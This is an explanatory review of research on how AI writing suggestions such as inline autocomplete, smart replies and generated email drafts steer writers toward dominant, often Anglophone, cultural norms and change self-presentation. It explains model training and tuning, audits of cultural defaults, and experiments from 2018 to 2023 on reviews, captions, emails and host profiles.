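# How AI writing suggestions steer people toward dominant cultural norms and change how they present themselves

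## How writing suggestions work and how they can steer a writer

AI writing suggestions are text that a program offers to someone who is writing, such as the next few words of a sentence, a whole email or a polished version of a paragraph. Large language models generate this text using statistical patterns learned from enormous collections of writing. Ordinary software now includes these tools. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) mentions Gmail, Google Docs and the note-taking application Notion, and notes that the Chrome and Edge browsers have autocomplete on by default. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gmail's "Help me write" button and Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook compose entire messages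 and adjust their tone.

A small number of models serve writers in very different places, and every suggestion carries some convention, such as a spelling, a degree of politeness or a favourite food. If those conventions come mainly from one population and everyone else accepts some of them, other people's writing becomes more like that population's. Researchers use the term homogenization when texts by different people become more alike than they would have been without the tool. Steering is a broader term for any systematic change that suggestions cause in what people write, whether or not anyone intended it.

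### Continuations, drafts and rewrites

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For example, a model might give "pizza" a probability of 20% and "biryani" 2% after "My favourite food is" (these figures are invented). The program can either take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and this choice matters for how suggestions steer a writer.

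This loop produces all suggestions, but the input text differs. For an inline suggestion, the short grey continuation at the cursor, the input is whatever the writer has typed, and the program stops after a few words. For a draft, the input is an instruction such as "ask my boss for two weeks' leave", and the loop runs to the end of the message. For a rewrite, the input is the writer's finished text plus a request to make it shorter or more professional, so the model has much more of the writer's wording to work from and can change all of it.

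The effort needed to resist a suggestion also differs. Agarwal and colleagues built a typical inline tool for their experiment. When a writer paused for 100 milliseconds, the page requested a continuation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took about half a second to respond. The writer could press Tab to accept the grey text, press Escape to reject it, or ignore it by continuing to type. Refusing took almost no effort, although the writer had read the words by then. The usual measure of uptake is the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown.

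When an AI writes a full draft, its wording stays unless the writer changes it. Sakai and colleagues gave participants an email window with a "Generate Draft" button, which produced a complete message to edit, send or discard. Writers who want to sound like themselves have to find and replace the sentences that don't, or start again. Studies of drafts therefore report AI reliance, the share of the final text that comes from the AI's suggestions. Checking an AI rewrite of one's own text takes a different kind of work, because a writer can notice that an apology has been deleted only by comparing the two versions line by line.

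### Why the default leans toward a majority

A model's default is what it suggests when the writer has given no cue about culture, topic or style. The default tends to follow the dominant norm, which is the convention of the group best represented or most rewarded in the model's training. That norm is often American or Western.

Much of this starts with the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages feeds many training collections, started a project in December 2024 to address its overrepresentation of English. Within English, American forms outnumber British ones. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and looked for them at each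 stage of a model's production. In six collections of pretraining text, American spellings made up 73% to 87% of occurrences and American vocabulary 61% to 75%. In 21 public datasets for later tuning, the American share was 76%. When ten models answered questions without a specified variety of English, a classifier labelled 66% to 79% of the answers American.

That last range is close to the 72% to 80% that the same classifier found in the pretraining text, so the models seem to reproduce the majority spelling and phrasing about as often as they occur in that text. The comparison leaves out variety markers, which are features peculiar to Indian or Nigerian English, such as the Indian courtesy formula "do the needful".

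Exaggeration can enter with tuning. After pretraining, developers adjust a model using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the raters still found the more predictable answer more helpful. They did. The effect on the model follows from the standard tuning objective. Among answers of equal merit, the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability raised to a power:

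new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the tuned model is penalized for moving away from the original. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, γ = 2 changes the odds to 0.36 to 0.16, or 69% to 31%. At γ = 5, the split is 88% to 12%.

It also matters who the raters are. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters drawn mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations will reward their own assumptions. The best evidence that tuning gives models a national outlook comes from geopolitics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven model families before and after tuning, and found that preferences among countries grew stronger in six of them. Models from all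 three Western laboratories moved against China, while those from three of the four Chinese laboratories moved in its favour. A lean toward America is therefore not inevitable, and a different developer can produce a different lean.

Two sets of controlled experiments show how tuning can tilt a model toward one side's views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned models on answers to American survey questions, mixing the majority opinions of two groups (Democrats and Republicans, for instance) in eleven proportions. On questions covered by the tuning, the models favored the larger group's opinion more often than its share of the training data, by about 6 to 14 percentage points on average. This overshoot shrank when the models reasoned before answering. On other questions, the models also shifted toward the larger group's opinion but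 mostly fell short of its share. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used training data that always took one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon favored that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side on request, mainly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Commercial tuning mixes many aims, so neither result shows how large the effect is in a real product.

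Tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), most of the small models trained on an artificial language produced output less varied than the language itself, but those trained on the smallest sample produced output that was more varied.

### One option on the screen

Even if a model matched its population's preferences exactly, a tool that showed only the most likely suggestion would steer people toward the majority's choice. In a hypothetical group of 100 writers, 60 prefer to open a work email with "Hi" and 40 prefer "Respected Sir". The tool suggests "Hi" to all of them. The 60 would have typed it anyway, but if a quarter of the other 40 accept, ten people switch and the share using "Hi" rises from 60% to 70%. In general, a majority share p becomes p + a(1 − p), where a is the fraction of the minority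 that accepts.

If the same tool instead picked its suggestion at random, showing "Hi" 60% of the time and "Respected Sir" 40% of the time, 24 of the 40 people who prefer "Respected Sir" would see "Hi", and six would accept it. Of the 60 who prefer "Hi", 24 would see "Respected Sir", and six would accept it. Twelve people would write a greeting they would not have chosen, but the number writing "Hi" would stay at 60. The ten-point shift in the first version comes entirely from always showing the more popular greeting.

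The example assumes that both camps accept suggestions at the same rate and that the tool has no information about who is writing, but neither assumption holds for real writers.

### Audits of cultural defaults

Researchers test a model's defaults by leaving the country or culture out of the prompt and seeing what the model fills in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asks questions that name no country and records which country's laws and agencies the answers assume. Earlier audits (Atari et al., 2023; Cao et al., 2023; Tao et al., 2024) gave models questionnaires designed for people, and the answers were close to those of WEIRD populations. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) repeated this test with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most scored closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture.

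In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used creative-writing prompts, which are closer to ordinary writing than a questionnaire is. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, as it responded, and compared that activity with a profile for each of 22 countries. The closest profile was the American one for 33.1% of responses and the British one for 26.9%, where an even spread would give each country about 4.5%. Seven of the 22 profiles belong to mainly English-speaking places, and none to South America or sub-Saharan Africa, so the exact figures depend on the list. *The Culture Within* (2026) also found Anglophone defaults, in a test of everyday behaviour across 75 countries.

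Khanuja and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which studies of human writing use as well. A program first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two lists. For lists of two numbers,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

With a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, giving a score of 0.96. Identical directions score 1, unrelated ones score 0, and opposite ones score −1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The score depends on topic as well as style, so two essays about pizza can score as similar even if their authors write very differently.

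Audits do not consistently find that models default to American norms. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named country. For death, the metaphors produced without a named country were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For family there was no significant difference, and for freedom they were closer to Brazil's than to those of the United States. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) also found mixed results. When there was no cue to a user's country, most models gave no guess, and the most common guess was the United States. Yet the same models answered in metric units rather than US ones.

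*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It found the Western clustering in models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. If training text drove this result, AceGPT-7B, a model tuned on Arabic text, should have moved toward Arab values, but it did not. The paper concludes that the clustering may reflect the instrument, ten survey questions in English, more than the models. This is a serious problem for the questionnaire audits, but much less of one for counts of spellings or comparisons of generated stories, which score the output directly. The safest reading is that defaults lean Anglophone in many kinds of text, and that anyone making the claim about a new kind has to check it there.

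### What a cue changes

The lean toward dominant norms weakens when the writer's own words hint at their background. Miao and colleagues planted hints in conversations, such as a French shop or a French telephone number. With one hint, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost perfect. Their answers adapted less reliably and often kept the wrong units. Telling the models to work out the user's background first largely closed this gap in the stronger ones.

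Telling a model the writer's country or preferred dialect weakens its cultural default but does not remove it. In the Gemma experiment, adding the sentence "I am from" followed by a country cut the combined American and British share from 60% to about 35%. In *The Culture Within*, naming the country raised the proportion of culturally fitting answers by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not consistently overcome the default. Nayeem and Rafiei report that asking for British English lowered GPT-4o's American-labelled answers to formal questions from 79% to 45%, but lowered those of StableLM, a small model from a British developer, only from 74% to 70%. The language of the request is also a cue. Sakai and colleagues found that all three models they tried wrote more indirect and apologetic emails when prompted in Japanese than in English.

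In the invented example, if a cue corrected the suggestion for half of the minority, 20 people instead of 40 would see the wrong greeting. Five of them would switch, and the share of people using "Hi" would rise only to 65%.

For inline suggestions the trouble is timing. At the start of a text the model has the least to go on, and the start is often where the writer settles the subject. The user of an embedded tool usually cannot give it instructions either, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. A drawing at the head of their paper shows an imaginary writer who was going to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity, sees "Sylvester Stallone" in grey, and lets it stand. Whatever the model offers from then on will suit an essay about Stallone. (GPT-4o's actual first suggestions to Indian writers became evidence in their experiment.)

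### Self-presentation and two schemes for describing culture

Self-presentation is choosing what to tell others about oneself and how to tell it, as in a profile, a bio or an application essay. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a theatre in which people manage the impression they make on an audience. He distinguished the impressions people give deliberately, mostly in words, from those they give off without meaning to. A written introduction consists almost wholly of the first kind, and it is short. Someone who uses all 50 words of a bio to describe their work leaves out family, faith and hometown, and the reader cannot tell whether the writer chose that topic unprompted or a tool suggested it. A tool that influences only the topic can therefore change how a person comes across, even if it adds nothing false.

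To choose topics that might reveal culture, Agarwal and colleagues used a model by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who pictured culture as an onion. The outer layer holds symbols, such as food, clothes and language. The next holds heroes, the real or fictional people a culture admires, and the third holds rituals, such as festivals and ways of greeting. An outsider can observe all of these. The core holds values, preferences so ingrained that people may be unaware of them. The experiment had one writing task per layer: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity, a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for leave.

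For emails, researchers more often use the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context communication. In high-context communication, which Hall associated with Japan, much of the meaning depends on the relationship and goes unsaid, and the writing is indirect, apologetic and careful of the other person's standing. In low-context communication, which Hall associated with the United States, the words state the meaning directly. Sakai and colleagues turned this distinction into a score by counting markers of indirectness and of softened imposition, such as apologies, per 100 words.

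Both schemes have long-standing critics. Brendan McSweeney objected in 2002 that Hofstede's national profiles generalize to whole countries from questionnaires given to employees of one company, IBM. Peter Cardon, reviewing the business-communication literature in 2008, found that few of the claims based on Hall's distinction had been tested empirically, and that those about directness had fared poorly. A country is also not the same thing as a culture, as Khanuja and colleagues concede about their own country profiles. The schemes are most useful as checklists for designing tasks and counting features. If a study finds that Indian writers mention different foods when they use a writing tool, that finding doesn't depend on whether Hofstede's onion model of culture is right.

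### Three claims to keep apart

Cohen's d measures how far two groups of scored texts differ. It is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of the scores). If one group averages 62, another averages 58, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that a random text from the higher group outscores a random text from the lower one about 56% of the time, a difference that is hard to see in any single pair of emails. At 0.8, the figure is 71%.

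Writing suggestions may make texts more alike, move them toward one group's norm, and influence writers without their noticing. Discussions often conflate these three effects, but each can occur without the others. If Indian and American writers used the same tool and each group moved halfway toward the other's style, their texts would become more alike without either group adopting the other's norm. If all Indian writers shifted toward American conventions by the same amount, they would still differ from one another as much as before.

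Showing that texts converge also takes different evidence from showing which direction they move in. Similarity scores among people writing with and without the tool can settle whether texts converge, but establishing direction requires a record of how each group writes unaided. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had 24 Indians and 29 Americans write alone, and 36 Indians and 29 Americans write with suggestions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that writing narrows toward the norms of English-speaking and better-off populations rather than toward a neutral centre. This is a claim about direction, so a high similarity score alone cannot support it.

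Measuring the text cannot show whether writers notice that the tool is changing what they write. The imaginary fan of Shah Rukh Khan sees that the tool has suggested someone else, but accepts the suggestion to save trouble. To find out how common this is, researchers have to ask people how they think the tool changed their writing and compare their answers with the log.

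## 2018 to 2022: Phone and email suggestions are found to change what people say

Until about 2018, designers judged writing suggestions mainly by how much typing they saved. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, found that about a quarter of email replies had 20 tokens or fewer, which led them to ask whether people could send such replies with one tap. The resulting Google tool, Smart Reply, usually puts three ready-made answers under an incoming email, and it soon assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. Smart Compose brought inline suggestions to Gmail in May 2018. Wu (2018), in *Smart Compose*, introduced it as a way to draft emails faster, and Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, reported that it saved over a billion typed characters a week.

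The usual tests could not have detected an effect on content. Chen and colleagues compared their model's suggestions with emails people had already written and counted exact matches. A suggestion that would have led the writer to choose different wording counted as a miss. Keyboard researchers mostly had people copy sentences as fast and as accurately as possible, as Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), so participants had no chance to say something else.

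### Restaurant reviews

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos let people choose their own words, but first tested whether the suggestions themselves leaned positive. Online reviews tend to be favourable (the average in their Yelp data was 3.59 stars out of 5), so they trained a phrase-prediction model on equal numbers of reviews from each star level. They then ran the model on existing reviews and asked crowdworkers whether its phrase or the reviewer's own next words sounded more positive. Even with balanced training data, the model's phrase was judged more positive in 164 of 263 comparisons at the start of a sentence. The researchers speculated that this might be because even one-star reviews often contain some kind words. Single-word suggestions showed no clear lean.

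In the main experiment, 38 people from a university participant pool each named and star-rated two restaurants they had found better than average and two they had found worse. They then reviewed all four on their own phones, making 152 reviews. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. To keep the suggestions plausible, the software swapped in a more slanted phrase only if the model assigned it a probability at least 36% as high as that of the phrase it replaced. The instructions called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as hints about what to write.

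Crowdworkers scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews written with the positive suggestions averaged 1.22, compared with 0.98 for those written with the negative ones (Cohen's d of roughly 0.4). This gap was 77% of the estimated effect of one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly.

That last result is weak evidence that writers resist negative suggestions, because the "negative" set was still mildly positive on average. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the gap may come from the positive set raising the tone, the negative set lowering it, or both. Participants' star ratings rose slightly after writing, by 0.27 with positive suggestions and 0.1 with negative ones, but the difference between these increases could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the text changed but not whether opinions did, a question other researchers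 studied from 2023.

Slanted suggestions also shifted the tone of reviews in follow-up studies by Bhat and colleagues, which are listed in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). In one follow-up, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), film reviewers who agreed with the slant mostly did not notice it, even when they looked back on the session, until the researchers told them. Reviewers who disagreed with the slant did notice it. One reviewer who was critical of a film complained that "even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively".

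### Shorter and more predictable captions

In 2020, Arnold and colleagues added the missing comparison with unaided writing. They asked 109 fluent English speakers in the United States and Canada to write specific, accurate captions for 12 photographs each, 1,308 captions in all. Each person used three keyboards: one that always showed three suggested words, one that never did, and one that showed them only when the model was confident, about half the time. The model was trained on other captions and had no access to the photographs, so it suggested words that captions usually contain.

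To compare captions written with and without suggestions, Arnold and colleagues called a word predictable if the model would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter, whether or not the keyboard was showing them. Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions, 13.9 with constant suggestions and 13.4 when the keyboard showed only confident suggestions. Unpredictable words fell from 6.7 per caption without suggestions to 5.6 with constant suggestions and 5.8 with only confident ones. With constant suggestions, predictable words rose slightly, which offset part of that loss, but the rise was within chance. With only confident suggestions, predictable words fell too, accounting for about a third of the lost words. Hiding the weaker suggestions, as Smart Compose does, did little to restore the unpredictable words.

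Two captions of the same train photograph show how more predictable wording can leave out detail. The caption in which 44% of the words were predictable mentions "an old brown train" and "a baby blue building". The one in which 62% were predictable reads "a train pulling into a quaint train station".

Saving effort cannot fully explain why people wrote shorter captions with suggestions. Typing without suggestions takes a tap for every letter, so people who only wanted to finish quickly would have written their shortest captions that way, but those captions were the longest. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, a writer about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where this could have happened. Suggestions also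 seemed to reduce the number of colour words, but the researchers thought of both analyses after seeing the data.

When asked which keyboard was best for accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions. The task was narrow, though, and Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same size. Arnold (2020) reports in a doctoral dissertation that phrase suggestions made captions even more predictable.

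A more predictable caption is closer to the patterns the model has learned, so this is evidence of movement toward a default. The study did not compare writers with one another, so it did not measure homogenization. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites a later test by Padmakumar and He, in which the similarity of argumentative essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

### The tone of smart replies

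In 2018, Hohenstein and Jung found that the smart replies suggested in a messaging app were excessively positive ("sounds great!"). In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments to test whether that tone carried over into the conversation.

In the first experiment, 219 pairs of crowdworkers chatted about how the Mechanical Turk job platform should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided, for each person separately, whether Google's smart replies would be available. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and having them raised the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2%. They also made a person's messages more positive, but only by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers excluded the smart replies themselves, the difference in positivity was no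 longer significant.

Hohenstein and colleagues also used the random assignment to study the effect on the other person. They compared people whose partners had smart replies with people whose partners did not, because comparing heavy users with light ones would mislead if people who like tapping smart replies are cheerful anyway. They attributed the difference to the smart replies the partners sent. By this estimate, a partner's smart replies made the other person's own typed messages more positive and led that person to rate the partner as more cooperative. But the more people believed their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they rated the partner, although their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

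In the second experiment, 291 pairs of participants were given Google's smart replies, a positive set, a negative set or none. Conversations with the negative set were less positive than those with the positive set (d = 0.35) or Google's (d = 0.32). Google's replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. When the smart replies were removed from the transcripts, the conversations hardly differed.

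The evidence that Google's product made conversations more cheerful is weak, but there is better evidence that a tool's tone enters a conversation through the suggested replies people send. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues similarly found smart replies more positive than human messages, but found no similar shift in what users typed themselves.

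Phrases suggested mid-sentence may affect writers differently from smart replies. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) interprets the later literature, including the 2018 review experiment, as showing that phrases can shape a writer's thinking even when the writer does not use them. This is plausible because a phrase appears while the writer is still deciding how the sentence will go, whereas a smart reply is a complete message to accept or ignore. But the review experiment did not separate accepted phrases from ignored ones, so it cannot show whether ignored phrases have this effect.

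### Native and non-native writers

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) examined whether some writers rely on suggestions more than others, which none of the experiments above did. They had 156 people, 40% of them native English speakers, each write four short emails, such as birthday wishes to a manager. Each person wrote one email without suggestions and the other three with one, three and six suggested phrases shown at a time. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 236,206 emails from the American energy company Enron.

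| Phrases shown at once | Acceptance rate | Suggested words per email | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 196 s |
| 1 | 10% | 14.7 | 188 s |
| 3 | 15% | 21.5 | 209 s |
| 6 | 19% | 19.7 | 247 s |

Suggesting one phrase at a time saved at most a few seconds, a difference that could be due to chance, and suggesting six added almost a minute. People used the suggestions anyway, and 22% said in open comments that they liked the inspiration. These results do not fit well with the belief that suggestions exist to save effort.

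Non-native writers accepted suggestions 17% of the time, compared with 12% for native writers. Both groups wrote emails of about 46 words, but suggested words made up nearly half of non-native writers' emails (21.4 words) and about a third of native writers' (14.5 words). Longer lists of suggestions also raised acceptance more among non-native writers than among native writers. Buschek and colleagues could not tell whether non-native writers found the phrases more helpful or had more trouble spotting problems with them.

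With suggestions, people also used fewer phrases specific to the recipient and more that would suit anyone. In the birthday emails, phrases containing "lovely" were 14 times as common without suggestions as with them, while phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them. In an email confirming a job interview, people with suggestions mentioned the earlier phone call less often and wrote "let me know if you have any questions" more often. The researchers picked these examples because the contrasts were large, and they tested only four scenarios.

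If people who write in a second language take more of their text from the tool, they will be more exposed to any norm in its suggestions. Buschek and colleagues did not test that, and "non-native" in their sample covered everyone from beginners to near-native speakers, many of them in Poland, Portugal and Italy. The email window also had the greeting already filled in, which removed one of the places where politeness conventions differ most.

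### Google removes gendered pronouns

Google's staff saw that default suggestions can carry social assumptions before most of this research appeared. In January 2018, a company scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose offered "Do you want to meet him?" *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'* (Global News, 2018), a Reuters story, reports that a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds but found none that was both free of bias and worthwhile. They then stopped the tool from suggesting gendered pronouns, which affected fewer than 1% of suggestions, and Google applied the same rule to Smart Reply. The company told Mashable that the policy was in place when Smart Compose launched that May (*Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*).

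Product teams made other choices of this kind. Kannan and colleagues let Smart Reply draw only on an approved collection of responses, to keep out replies such as "thanks hon!" (too familiar) and "yup, got it thx" (too informal). According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), if two of the three suggestions were positive, the system made sure the third was negative. Chen and colleagues gave Smart Compose each user's locale so that its suggestions could match regional spellings such as "behavior" and "behaviour".

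These decisions show that the makers knew a default could carry a social assumption, but not that anyone at Google expected the tool to change how people write. The stated worry about pronouns was that a wrong guess about someone's gender would offend. Blocking gendered pronouns was also unusually easy because English has only a handful of them, whereas there is no list of phrases that make a request for leave sound American. Google did have staff outside the United States look for local cultural problems, and Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters that "in each language, the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different". Those staff were looking for offensive suggestions, so a polite suggestion that happened to be American would pass their review.

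### AI-mediated communication

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gave researchers a common name for these tools and an agenda for studying them. It defined AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve some goal. The definition excludes talking to Apple's assistant Siri, because Siri doesn't represent anyone. It also excludes the ranking of posts on Facebook, which supports communication only indirectly.

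They proposed several ways to compare tools, including how much of the message the tool changes, how far it acts without supervision and what it is meant to achieve, such as making the sender seem trustworthy. A spelling corrector changes little, while a program that writes a whole dating profile changes almost everything and is meant to shape the impression the profile makes.

Earlier theories of online communication assumed that a message expresses its sender's intentions, so readers can learn about the person from the wording. Hancock and colleagues asked what happens when software supplies the wording. Readers might stop treating style as evidence about the writer, or they might keep attributing all of it to the writer, just as they still blame people for spelling mistakes that a spellchecker missed.

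The article's most interesting question about self-presentation is whether people whose messages are made funnier or more outgoing by a tool will start to feel funnier or more outgoing themselves. The question concerns identity shift, the finding that people who present themselves selectively online come to see themselves as they present themselves. Nobody knew the answer, and the article reports no experiment of its own.

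Hancock and colleagues also argued that Just Not Sorry, a browser extension aimed at women, presents a brasher style as the right one by flagging words such as "sorry" and "I think" as weakening a message. They thought AI tools might make language more uniform or split it into more separate group styles, depending on whose text the suggestions came from.

### Topic, culture and awareness

The earlier experiments could not answer such questions because their tasks settled the subject in advance. The reviewers had already committed to four restaurants, the caption writers were given a photograph to describe, and the chat partners and email writers had assignments. A suggestion could make a review warmer or a caption plainer, but it was unlikely to change what the text was about.

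The experiments also did not compare cultures. Buschek and colleagues compared writers with different levels of English, but an Indian writer may be a native speaker and still follow different conventions from an American. None of the experiments recorded how different cultural groups write without suggestions, so none could show one group moving toward another's norm.

There was little evidence on whether people noticed the suggestions' influence. About half of Buschek's participants felt that the suggestions had influenced their wording, yet native writers tended to deny having used words they would not have chosen themselves. In the review experiment, a technical error kept the planned rating questions from appearing, so Arnold and colleagues had to rely on written comments. These comments were more favourable about the positive suggestions, which were also the ones that went with more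 positive reviews.

None of these experiments had asked people to introduce themselves, the task in which the choice of topic matters most. In 2023, researchers gave people that task and an AI assistant that kept steering them toward one subject.

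## 2023: An assistant biased toward one topic changes how people introduce themselves

*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people introduced themselves to potential guests on an online hospitality platform like Airbnb. As they typed, an assistant suggested continuations, which they could accept, replace with a new suggestion or ignore. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. One mostly suggested text about hobbies and interests, one about work and education, and one about hospitality and guests. Participants did not know which one they had.

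### Three versions of GPT-2

All three assistants ran on GPT-2, the early OpenAI model that Buschek and colleagues had used for their email experiment. An earlier research project had collected Airbnb host profiles and labelled their sentences by topic. From the sentences that dealt with a single topic, Poddar and colleagues took 1,085 about interests, 885 about work and education, and 908 about hospitality. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on 90% of each set for five passes. This training makes each copy more likely to produce text that resembles its examples. In an invented example, a copy trained on sentences about hobbies becomes more likely to follow "I" with "love hiking" than with "work as a nurse".

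To check the bias, the researchers gave each copy nine very short openings, such as "I", "We" and "As a", and sorted the resulting sentences with a classifier, a program trained to recognize a sentence's topic. About 83% of sentences from the interests model were on the intended topic, compared with 75% for hospitality and 70% for work. These figures are approximate because the classifier made some errors. They also measure the bias only at the start of a text, before a writer's own words affect the suggestions. The researchers did not report how many of the suggestions people saw were on topic.

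### Word counts by topic

Two researchers read the finished introductions, assigned each sentence or part of a sentence to interests, work, hospitality or "other", and counted the words. They had rejected and replaced 12 submissions of fewer than 55 words and dropped eight more because a fault kept the assistant from making suggestions. That left 192 people and 21,843 words, or about 114 words each.

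| Average words about | Interests assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.64 | 7.30 | 10.21 |
| Work and education | 5.58 | 14.26 | 6.19 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.45 | 28.79 | 40.72 |

People wrote the most about each topic when their assistant was tuned to suggest it. Those with the work assistant wrote more than twice as much about work as either of the other groups. The difference was eight or nine words, roughly one sentence in a text of 114 words, but a short introduction often has only one sentence about a job. The other two groups averaged about six words about work, so many of those people probably didn't mention it at all.

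The hospitality result looks weaker, because people with the interests assistant wrote almost as much about guests as people with the hospitality assistant did. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the task was about hosting and everyone wrote a lot about guests anyway, so suggestions could add little. This explanation fits the comparison with the interests assistant but not the one with the work assistant, where the gap was 11.9 words. That is nearly as large as the widest gap for interests (12.3) and larger than either gap for work.

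A simpler explanation is that people varied more in how much they wrote about hospitality. After the researchers' statistical adjustments, the typical spread was 30 words for hospitality, 19 for interests and 16 for work. Dividing the raw gaps by these spreads gives a rough Cohen's d of 0.5 to 0.6 for interests and for work. For hospitality, it is 0.4 against the work assistant and 0.1 against the interests assistant. With about 64 people in each group, an effect of 0.1 can't be distinguished from chance.

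### Does a suggestion matter if nobody accepts it?

The obvious explanation for the table is that people accepted sentences about hobbies and so ended up with more words about hobbies. Poddar and colleagues argue that this was not the whole story. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts how much a person wrote about a topic from several factors at once. For words about interests, it was roughly:

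predicted words = 3.1 + 9.9·I + 0.2·H − 0.2·A + 0.2·(I × A) + 0.3·(H × A) + terms for writing time and age

I is 1 for people with the interests assistant, and H is 1 for people with the hospitality assistant. Each is 0 for everyone else, so both are 0 for people with the work assistant. A is the number of words the person accepted. When A is 0, the formula predicts that a person with the interests assistant will write 9.9 more words about interests than a similar person with the work assistant. The raw gap was 12.3 words, so most of it remains for people who accepted nothing. The researchers concluded from this that the assistant also influenced topic choice "indirectly by merely displaying possible continuations".

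This is weak proof, partly because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship. Suppose that accepting one short phrase about hiking prompts a person to type ten more words about local trails, while further accepted phrases add little, and people who accept nothing write nothing extra. A straight line could not fit the jump from zero to one accepted phrase, so it would wrongly predict extra words for people who accepted nothing. The paper does not report how many people accepted nothing, so readers cannot check the prediction against them.

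Which assistant a person got also affects whether they accept its words, so adjusting for acceptance undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. People who accept nothing from the interests assistant may have little wish to discuss their hobbies, while people who accept nothing from the work assistant may want to discuss mainly their hobbies. Comparing these two groups means comparing different kinds of people. In this example the error would hide an indirect influence, but other patterns of acceptance could make one seem to exist when it doesn't.

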